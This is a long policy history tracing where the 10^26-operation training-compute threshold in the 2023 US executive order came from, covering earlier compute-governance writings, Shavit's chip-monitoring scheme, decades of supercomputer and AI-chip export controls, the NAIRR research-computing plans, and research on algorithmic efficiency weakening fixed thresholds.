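A rule does not need all four properties. Reporting requirements depend mostly on quantifiability, because companies have to know whether they are above the threshold, and on detectability, because officials need some chance of noticing a company that doesn't report. Excludability matters more for licences and export controls, which work only if the government can keep hardware from someone. The supply chain helps with both kinds of rule, because a regulator who knows where the chips went has fewer places to look.

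Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, also list weaknesses of governing compute. Some specialised models are dangerous but need little compute. The compute required for a given performance falls as algorithms and chips improve. Monitoring can expose trade secrets and personal data, and control over compute could concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, a much narrower approach than Berglas's plan to slow down every processor in the world.

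Their paper came out in February 2024, almost four months after the executive order, so its list cannot have influenced the drafters in that form, but each argument on it was available by the end of 2021.

### Was there a legal threshold before 2023?

None of the pre-2023 works described above proposed requiring anyone who trains a model with more than a stated number of operations to do something, such as notify an agency. These are the best-known writings on the subject, but an obscure forum post or consultation response could have proposed such a rule without attracting notice.

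Several earlier sources contained part of the idea of regulating training compute. Berglas proposed a legal duty with a numerical threshold, but the threshold was for a processor's speed and memory. In 2016, Scherer suggested a limit on test computers, which was probably also about speed, but he gave no figure. OpenAI's 2018 post measured training compute, but only to describe a trend.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post about the OpenAI data, also describes a milestone that tied a total amount of compute to a level of ability. Ryan Carey had suggested watching for the point at which an AI project used as much compute as running a human brain for 18 years. With good enough algorithms, such a system might match an 18-year-old. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the two brain estimates in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would put the milestone at either 6 × 10^22 or 6 × 10^25 operations.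 The lower figure is less than GPT-3 used, and the higher one is almost 200 times what it used. Carey's method could produce a number, but the range is too wide for a law, and he meant it as a forecast.

By the end of 2022, an official could have taken the unit, the counting methods and the reasons for using compute as a metric from published work. The threshold figure, and the decision to attach a legal duty to it, would have had to come from somewhere else.

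### How Shavit proposed to catch a cheat

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student at Harvard, published the most detailed scheme for monitoring compute up to that point. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after DeepMind's model, describes how a government could check compliance with rules on large training runs, whether set by its own laws or by a treaty. Shavit wanted to do this without restricting consumer devices or revealing companies' models and data to inspectors.

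The scheme works as follows:

1. The inspectors keep track of advanced AI chips from the factory onwards, so that they know who owns each one.
2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each saves only its own portion.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. It gives the inspectors hashes of these files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents.
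4. The inspectors pick a random sample of chips, confirm that the owner still has them and read their logs.
5. For each saved portion of weights, the developer has to identify the matching transcript. The two sides then check together that training in the way the transcript describes would really have produced those weights.
6. Once the inspectors know the transcript is genuine, they check whether the run it describes obeyed the rules.

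Tracking the supply chain is meant to stop developers from cheating by training on secret chips. Random inspections are meant to stop them from hiding the logs, and the check in step 5 is meant to stop them from inventing a transcript.

Sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run that leaves a trace on each. If inspectors examine m chips at random, the probability that they miss all 1,000 is about 0.99^m. This falls below 5% when m reaches 299, or 0.3% of the chips. If the run used 10% of the chips, 29 inspections would be enough. Larger runs are therefore easier to catch, which suits a rule aimed at the largest models.

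Storing the logs would also be cheap. Five copies of an 80-gigabyte chip's memory would take up 400 gigabytes, which would cost $20 at five cents per gigabyte.

Making the evidence trustworthy is the hard part. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure areas of commercial chips, and an owner with a good laboratory and plenty of time might be able to forge the logs. Shavit defined what a proof of a training transcript would have to achieve but did not supply a finished method. General cryptographic proofs that a computer performed a calculation correctly took far longer to produce than the calculation itself, so they were impractical for a run that already occupied thousands of chips for months. A developer could also train a model that complied with the rules, then fine-tune it for a forbidden purpose on unmonitored hardware at a small fraction of the original cost.

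Shavit's design also faced political difficulties, since a treaty would need the cooperation of the countries that make and buy the chips, and a government that had acquired enough chips could expel the inspectors. Shavit presented the design as a set of narrow technical problems for others to solve. That was more than earlier writers on compute had offered, but officials could not have implemented the design in 2023.

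Shavit's paper also didn't say what the rules should be, because his method could check many different limits on training. Section 4.2, seven months later, set thresholds but did not require chip logs, transcripts or random inspections. Its requirement to report the location and size of large clusters overlaps a little with Shavit's register of chips, but it relied on companies to report their training runs honestly.

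## Did chip export controls supply the model for a compute threshold?

For more than 30 years before the executive order of 2023, American officials had used computing performance to decide when a company needed a licence to sell goods abroad. These export controls are a close precedent for section 4.2's threshold for computing clusters, but a poor one for the main threshold of 10^26 operations, because they were based on a machine's speed, not the total number of operations it performed.

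### Limits in MTOPS

Fast computers help weapons designers. For example, a country that has already tested nuclear weapons can simulate explosions on a supercomputer and so carry out fewer tests, which also makes its progress easier to hide. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the rules that followed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). Engineers calculated this theoretical speed from a machine's design. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted in 1998 that the figure indicated raw speed and not how well a machine would do a given job.

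Officials had to keep raising the limit. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it went from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and finally, in 2002, 190,000. The 2002 limit was nearly a thousand times the 1992 figure, equivalent to doubling every year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporters would have needed a licence for each of them under the 1992 rule.

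The limit of 28,000 MTOPS, announced in August 2000, illustrates how officials chose these numbers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), they expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine with eight processors to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit slightly above it. The limit therefore depended much more on what the government thought it could still control than on what a weapons designer needed. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report to Congress mentioned only 22.

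A limit on single machines also had a gap, since anyone could link many small computers. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from readily available parts. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring this led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO still concluded that the system was ineffective. Section 4.2 largely avoided this gap by counting all the linked machines in a data centre.

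One of the old rules worked like a reporting requirement. Under a law of November 1997, a company planning to sell a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a country such as China, Russia or India had to notify the Commerce Department first. It needed a licence only if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days. American companies were therefore reporting to Commerce under a computing threshold 26 years before section 4.2, but they were reporting foreign sales, while section 4.2 required reports on their own computers and models.

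Officials also had trouble finding out where the computers went. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules, and that moving them to a civilian centre took two years of negotiations. In January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers.

### A new formula in 2006

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), explained that the old formula was difficult to calculate and counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at. As a result, it overstated ordinary computers' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. Some people had suggested counting processors instead, but that and the other alternatives were hard to define or required more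 confidential data from manufacturers.

The new measure counted only high-precision operations, on numbers at least 64 bits (binary digits) long, and multiplied the speed by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × speed in trillions of operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The bureau considered vector machines more useful for national security work. A vector machine crossed the 0.75 limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and any other machine crossed it at 2.5 trillion.

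This was a sensible way to single out the computers that weapons laboratories wanted in 2006, but it meant the controls no longer covered the arithmetic that AI would need. Developers train neural networks mostly using short numbers, typically 16 bits long. When the government decided to restrict AI chips, it needed a measure that counted operations on short numbers again.

### The rule of October 2022

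The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published that measure in a rule dated 7 October 2022. A company needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met two tests:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more in total.

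Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

312 × 16 = 4,992

The chip's score is only 4% over the threshold, which suggests that officials chose the number with that chip in mind. The rule used the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so officials did not have to test a chip to find its score.

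The second test makes sense because a large model trains on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But manufacturers could avoid this part of the rule by slowing a chip's links. A chip with the A100's score but links running at 500 gigabytes per second, for example, would not have needed a licence under it. A year later the bureau issued an update that it said would close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm.

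The rule also required a licence for certain chips and computers if the exporter knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical maximum of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume would hold 400 racks of the size the bureau gave as an example, 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The definition needed some such limit because otherwise all the computers a large company owned might have counted as one supercomputer.

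The bureau would refuse most applications by default, and it expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 applications a year. It gave military reasons for the rule, including China's work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and also mentioned the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The rule describes AI as a tool for these purposes and does not discuss the risk that a developer might lose control of a model or that a member of the public might misuse one.

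### Speed and total work

The cluster threshold in Section 4.2 of the order has much the same form as the 2022 definition of a supercomputer. Both combine a theoretical maximum speed with a physical boundary, which is a single data centre in the order and a volume in the 2022 definition. The order also set a minimum networking speed, as the chip rule had done, though a much lower one of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. Its computing threshold of 10^20 operations per second is 1,000 times higher than the 2022 figure. The difference in hardware is smaller, because chips process the 64-bit numbers in the 2022 definition more slowly than the shorter numbers used in AI. An official who knew the export rule could have written the cluster threshold by adjusting its parts. The order imposed a much lighter duty, since the owner of a cluster only had to report it.

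The threshold of 10^26 operations, by contrast, is a total, and export rules do not limit how long a machine runs. The table shows how long a machine exactly at each limit would take to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. The comparison is rough because the limits count different kinds of operations.

| Limit | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, 1992 (195 MTOPS) | 1.95 × 10^8 | 16 billion years |
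| Computer, 2002 (190,000 MTOPS) | 1.9 × 10^11 | 17 million years |
| Non-vector computer, 2006 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 1.3 million years |
| Single chip, 2022 (16-bit numbers) | 3 × 10^14 | 10,600 years |
| Supercomputer, 2022 (64-bit numbers) | 10^17 | 32 years |
| Cluster in the 2023 order | 10^20 | 12 days |

Speed is a natural measure for export control because a licensing official can read a chip's speed in a brochure before the chip leaves the country, but can't tell how long the buyer will run it. A rule about models has to measure the total computation used in training because, as Tim Fist noted of the order's cloud provisions, a smaller cluster can do the same training if it runs for longer. Thirty years of export limits had given the order's drafters plenty of experience with limits on speed but none with limits on total computation.

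### Buchanan's account of the chip controls

Some of the people were the same, however. Ben Buchanan, who had argued in 2020 that Washington should concentrate on chips, joined the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he describes a small group of officials who arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important. Besides himself, he names Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. The scaling laws and GPT-3 had persuaded them, but most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, heard them out, and they spent 2021 and 2022 getting the chip controls through.

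Buchanan says the theory behind the chip controls "was worked out long before", and that many of the group had written about the subject in 2019 and 2020. He remembers someone telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory but that they were now doing the practice, and he came to agree that the theory was often the easy part. Because he was talking about the chip controls, his remarks are not evidence that the 2023 order was ready-made. The theory was presumably that of his 2020 essays, which dealt with competition between countries and not with reporting by American companies.

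Even for chips, the theory did not supply the right numbers. Buchanan says he would have liked to use in 2022 the measure the government adopted a year later, which accounted for performance density (how much computing a chip does for its size). He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips use, earlier than the government did.

Buchanan's account calls for some caution because he is looking back on a policy he is proud of, but his published essays confirm that he held these views before he joined the government. In a December 2024 conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, transcribed in *International AI Policy* (2024), the interviewer asked him whether officials in 2022 had been thinking about the growth of large general-purpose models. Buchanan declined to speak for anyone else and added that China's military use of the chips was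 justification enough.

The staff who worked on the chip controls and the 2023 order overlapped, and Buchanan is the clearest case. In the same conversation, he spoke of the order as something "we did". When the interviewer quoted a complaint that the order and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* seemed to come from a different administration than a 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, Buchanan replied that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people". He can't have meant this literally, because he went on to credit the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team.

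People working on the order therefore knew the export thresholds at first hand, but a documented link also requires evidence that they used them, which is missing. They probably borrowed the cluster threshold, given its similar form, especially as the order gave the job to the Commerce Department, which already ran the export controls. For 10^26, there is no similar rule they could have borrowed.

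### Export controls after the order

The training threshold later entered export law. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement for exporting advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration began to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

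The government kept its controls on chips for China but relaxed some of them, as it had in the 1990s. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of denial for applications to export Nvidia's H200, a much faster chip than the A100, and similar or slower chips. Officials now judge these applications case by case.

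A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The government was worried that buyers there would pass the chips on. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order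 had called only for reports on foreign cloud customers.

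## What did plans for public research computing contribute?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American plan to give academics the computing power and data that AI research requires. Export controls were meant to keep chips from rivals, while the NAIRR's planners wanted to share computing more widely at home. In June 2022, two researchers commenting on the plan proposed that publicly funded projects should face stricter review the more compute they used, with tiers probably defined by number of operations. The officials who received the comment left the proposal out of their plan, and the plan did not supply the compute threshold in the 2023 executive order. But the proposal is closer to section 4.2 of that order than anything in the better-known writings on compute.

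### From a research cloud to a $2.6 billion plan

In 2020, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University called for a national research cloud for academics. Congress ordered a study of the idea through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The act required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, to set up a task force. It listed nine matters for the task force's plan to cover, including ownership, security, privacy and funding, but not whether models trained on the new computers might be dangerous.

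The task force started work in June 2021 with 12 members from government, universities and private organisations. They included Li and Andrew Moore, who ran the AI division of Google's cloud business. In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources. Most of the rest would go to an independent organisation that would run the system under NSF's supervision.

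Under the plan, researchers would apply through a single website for time on machines belonging to universities, national laboratories and cloud companies. Academics, non-profits, government agencies and small firms with federal research grants could all apply. Because AI hardware quickly becomes outdated, the government would spend $750 million on new resources every two years. Some of that money could go to the cloud companies whose dominance the plan was meant to offset.

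At full size, the system would provide 140 to 180 million hours a year on machines with four AI chips each. That is enough for 150,000 researchers to have about 1,000 hours each, or for half as many researchers and up to 120 projects on the scale of GPT-3. If the chips were Nvidia A100s running at 30% of their peak speed, one researcher's 1,000 hours would be about 1.3 × 10^21 operations, less than half a per cent of GPT-3's training compute. At that speed, the whole system would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations a year, enough to train two models at the order's threshold if nobody else used it.

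The task force had no use for operations as a unit, so it did not do this conversion. It budgeted in machine-hours, dollars and credits, and specified that its most powerful computer should be able to train a model with one trillion parameters. The report's examples of very large models include one from Google with 1.6 trillion parameters and one from Beijing with 1.75 trillion. Both were mixtures of experts, so their parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation they needed.

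### Sharing compute or watching it

The task force argued that AI research had come to depend on resources that only large companies, rich universities and national laboratories could afford. Leading academics were moving to a handful of corporations. Private investment in AI had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies had fallen. The task force thought this made the field less inventive and its products more biased. It also thought that researchers with better access could help audit AI systems and make them safer.

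Section 4.2 of the order depends on the same scarcity, which makes regulation easier by leaving the government only a few companies to watch. The task force, by contrast, saw this concentration as a problem to solve.

The government could pursue both policies in the October 2023 executive order because the NAIRR was far too small to bring them into conflict. Sharing enough computing would have increased the number of developers the government had to oversee. But the NAIRR's budget of about $440 million a year was under half a per cent of private investment in AI in 2021 (a loose comparison, because investors were paying for much more than computing). The largest projects in the task force's capacity estimates were on the scale of GPT-3, far below the order's threshold.

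A programme like the NAIRR also lets officials attach conditions to the free computing time they hand out. Most regulators would need a new law to get that power.

### GovAI's two recommendations

The White House's *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) invited public comment on the task force's interim report by 30 June 2022. The 24 responses included one from Anthropic, one from Matt Sheehan and three others, and one from Yonadav Shavit and four colleagues, nine months before Shavit published his scheme for monitoring chips. Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung responded on the last day for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford.

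Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, first recommended giving academics access to large models that others had already trained. They expected companies to become less willing to let people download such models, so researchers would have to use an API (application programming interface) to send requests to models running on someone else's computers. They recommended that the NAIRR host models in this way, let researchers spend their computing budgets on models hosted elsewhere, and look for ways to persuade companies to take part.

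Their case was partly about cost. PaLM, a Google language model published that spring, had cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train. A study of GPT-3's bias against Muslims had probably used fewer than 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and received answers of similar length. At six cents per 1,000 tokens, 10,000 such prompts and answers would cost about $24.

An API also offers some protection against misuse that published weights do not. The host can watch for suspicious activity, such as someone generating large amounts of political content, and can restrict how people use the riskiest models.

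Heim and Anderljung's other recommendation was to set tiers of access to compute. The task force's interim report had proposed similar tiers for sensitive data, with more checks on people who wanted the most private records. Heim and Anderljung wanted tiers for compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable and so can do more good or harm. They thought that judging projects only by their intended use would not be enough for general models.

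A researcher who wanted a small amount of compute would describe the project, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional spot checks. For the largest projects, the NAIRR could require:

- compliance with the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was then writing;
- a longer review, and a policy on how the researchers would publish the model and who could use it;
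- an outside audit or a red-team exercise, or early access for a few dozen researchers, with payments to those who found flaws.

Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the boundaries between tiers at a fraction of the compute used in the final training run of the best current systems, "likely measured in FLOPs". They thought the thresholds should probably differ between fields, because the best protein-folding models needed much less compute than the best language models.

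GovAI did not say what the fraction should be, but PaLM shows how the method would work. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D formula its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If the fraction were a tenth, the strictest tier for language models would have started at 2.5 × 10^23, slightly below GPT-3, and every GPT-3-scale project in the task force's plans would have needed the full review. GovAI's method would therefore have covered models that already existed, whereas the executive order's threshold, at about 40 times PaLM's compute, was above virtually all of them.

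Heim and Anderljung partly acknowledged a mismatch in the method. The published figures count only a model's final training run, but a grant of computing time also has to cover experiments and failed attempts. Training a thousand small models could use as much compute as training one large model, but would be much less concerning. The NAIRR would have had to ask applicants about their largest planned run as well as their total compute.

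A bigger limitation is that the rule would have applied only to people who asked the government for computing. An academic training a copy of GPT-3 might have needed an outside audit, while Google could have trained a model ten times larger without telling anyone.

### What the task force kept

The NAIRR Task Force listed GovAI among the organisations that had commented, and it reviewed the responses while preparing its final report. That report contains a rule that larger requests should get more scrutiny. Staff would have two weeks to approve a request for about $1,000 worth of computing, while expert panels would meet every quarter to judge larger ones.

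Applicants for larger amounts of computing had to describe their work, their funding and how much computing they needed. This resembles GovAI's second recommendation, but its purpose seems to have been different. The information would help a panel decide who should get scarce computing resources, and any computing centre with more demand than capacity needs a rule like this.

The task force also drafted a bill for Congress that would have required a review of applications and audits of research, both covering matters such as ethics, privacy and the safety of the AI systems that users developed. The bill did not make the review depend on compute. The review is also not good evidence of GovAI's influence, because the task force had already held a session on responsible AI reviews in April 2022, almost three months before GovAI wrote to it.

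| | Heim and Anderljung, June 2022 | NAIRR Task Force, January 2023 | Section 4.2, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Users of public computing | Users of public computing | Companies developing the largest models |
| Unit | Operations, probably | Value of the computing requested | Operations |
| Where closer scrutiny starts | An unstated fraction of the largest current training runs | About $1,000 | 10^26 operations |
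| Different thresholds by field | Yes | No | Yes, for biological models |
| What happens above it | Risk review, with audits or red-team tests | Expert review of the proposal | Reports to the government |

The task force's final report has no plan for access to pre-trained models through an API. Its position on open release was almost the opposite of GovAI's. Heim and Anderljung had warned that releasing some models openly could lead to misuse. The task force recommended open source as the principle for anything developed with federal money, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data but none for models that might be dangerous.

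The task force did not explain these choices. Congress had asked it how to widen access, and an expensive review of the most ambitious academic projects would have made access harder. It may also have thought that universities were too far behind the leading companies for their models to pose much danger.

### Familiarity without a number

The executive order directed NSF to launch a pilot of the NAIRR in line with the task force's recommendations, so its drafters knew of the task force's work and used it. This documented link covers only the pilot. The task force's final report contained no training-compute threshold to borrow, and section 4.2 of the order does not mention the report.

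GovAI's comment was nearly a worked-out proposal for a condition on research grants, with a unit, a method for choosing a figure and a duty on identifiable people. To turn it into section 4.2, an official would still have had to choose the number, apply the duty to private companies and find the legal power to impose it. Its separate thresholds for different fields are a precedent for the order's lower limit on biological models, although Heim and Anderljung gave a technical reason for them and did not mention biological weapons at that point. There is no evidence that the order's drafters read the comment. If GovAI influenced them, it was more likely through later work such as *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), whose lead author was Anderljung.

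Some officials were involved in both policies. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, co-signed the letter introducing the task force's report and still held that job when President Biden signed the order. Elham Tabassi, a member of the task force, worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the order directed to write guidance for red-team tests. After 18 months of meetings about who had enough computing power, people in these offices would not have found it strange to base a rule on compute. Even this contribution was probably modest, because Ben Buchanan and his White House colleagues had reached the same view of compute through scaling laws and chips.

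### The pilot since 2024

The task force had suggested running a pilot on existing computers while the government built the full system. NSF launched one in January 2024, with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Academics who could not match the largest companies' resources thus got access to some of those resources from the companies themselves. The pilot offered models as well as computing and data, which was part of what GovAI had wanted.

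The National AI Research Resource pilot continued after President Biden's AI executive order was revoked in January 2025, and President Trump's AI Action Plan supported it. By autumn 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later the total was about 900 teams and educators, in all 50 states.

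The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids for a permanent operations centre. NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director had served on the task force. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year for coordination, a website, training and support, whereas the task force had budgeted about $60 million a year for the organisation running the NAIRR.

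The aims have changed too. The task force's four goals were innovation, diversity of talent, capacity and trustworthy AI. Bruch leaves out diversity and lists faster discovery, a larger and better-trained workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress on the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI.

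## Was it known before 2023 that better algorithms would weaken a compute threshold?

Yes, researchers had shown by May 2020 that as algorithms improved, developers needed less computation to train a model to a given standard, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. One of them had helped to introduce training compute as a metric two years earlier. The trend is a problem for a rule like section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order, because a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model every year. A developer could eventually build a model as dangerous as the ones the order was meant to catch without reaching 10^26 operations, and so without telling the government.

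### Matching AlexNet with less computation

Danny Hernandez, co-author of OpenAI's 2018 post on training compute, measured the trend with Tom Brown, a colleague there. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, as a fixed standard. For 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses. They trained newer networks until each did at least as well, and multiplied three numbers:

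operations per image × images in the training set × passes through the set

By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed only a forty-fourth as many operations as AlexNet to reach the standard. It took about four passes, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and used half as many operations per pass. This reduction is equivalent to halving the operations every 16 months for seven years. Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same period.

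Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that their result depends on some debatable choices. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes through the training data as after 90, and stopping it there would have made the gain 30-fold. A small change to the newer networks' learning schedule often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. Gains were faster in some other fields. For example, the computation needed to match an early neural translation system fell 61-fold in three years.

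Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure probably understated progress in image recognition, because it left out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Matching AlexNet by enlarging an older system might have taken far more computation than AlexNet did. A regulator can mostly ignore this omission, because a threshold aimed at a new ability starts to weaken only after someone builds a model with that ability.

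### A faster estimate with a wide margin

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate without retraining anything. Starting from a collection of 124 published image-recognition models, they fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on "effective" compute and "effective" data. Each of these grows with the amount used and also with the year, as researchers learn to use it better. On a logarithmic scale, their estimate for compute was

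effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(operations)

Doubling the operations adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159, so it takes 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months, for better algorithms to add as much as a doubling. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to random resamples of the data, the average estimate was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

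Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why Hernandez and Brown had found slower progress. Hernandez and Brown had retrained old networks with modern software, which gave those networks the benefit of later improvements, and they had measured progress at AlexNet's accuracy, which was an easy standard. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the computation needed to label 60% of images correctly at the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while for 88% it halved about every three weeks. The three-week figure mainly reflects how poorly early networks performed at that level, so it is not a sound basis for projections. But a threshold for the most capable models concerns hard tasks, so Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months may be too slow to plan on.

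### What happens to 10^26

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. The table shows how much computation other developers would later need to reproduce it.

| Halving time | After one year | After three years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 months (slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval) | 7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 6 years 11 months |
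| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 years 5 months |
| 9 months (Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate) | 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 years 6 months |
| 4 months (fast end of the interval) | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 | 1 year 1 month |

If the compute requirement halves every nine months, it falls to a sixteenth after three years. The model would then be below both the American threshold and the European Union's 10^25.

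After three years, the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of nearly 200. So an official in early 2023 could have known that a compute threshold would weaken, but not whether it would last one year or seven. The estimates were also for image recognition, while the order mainly covered general-purpose models.

### Who benefits from better algorithms?

AI governance researchers were also thinking about efficiency by 2020, though about data efficiency. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if machine learning needed fewer examples. They described an *access effect*, in which more people can reach any given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, in which anyone can reach a higher level with the same amount of data.

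Tucker and colleagues doubted the common expectation that efficiency would help small companies catch up, because an improvement that makes users 5% more active is worth more to a company with more users. They were also unsure how efficiency would affect misuse. One system could make a deepfake, a faked video of a real person, from as few as 32 frames of footage, and would have been much less of a threat if it had needed thousands of hours. But more efficient methods also help people build defences.

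In November 2023, a few weeks after the executive order, Pilz, Heim and Brown applied the two effects to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. (Brown is Nicholas Brown of the RAND Corporation, not Tom Brown.) They credited Tucker and colleagues with many of the ideas. They considered better algorithms and cheaper hardware together, because a developer with a fixed budget benefits from both. The cost of training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

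In an example where only algorithms improve, one company trains its models with 10^26 operations, another uses 10^25, and the computation needed for a given performance halves every nine months. After two and a half years, the smaller company can match the larger one's first model (the access effect), but the larger company can now use its 10^26 operations to train a model that would originally have taken 10^27 (the performance effect). The smaller company stays two and a half years behind, and a company with 10^24 operations stays five years behind. The delay grows if the largest developers also increase their budgets faster than everyone else, as they have done.

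Defenders of thresholds can therefore reply that better algorithms improve the most capable models as well as reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so new abilities, including dangerous ones, should still appear first in the largest training runs. The case for thresholds in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* depends on this point.

The reply is a good one if the government wants early warning of new dangers, because watching the largest developers gives it a couple of years to prepare before others catch up. But the objection still holds if the government wants to know about every model that could help someone make a weapon, since that ability will spread to models below the threshold.

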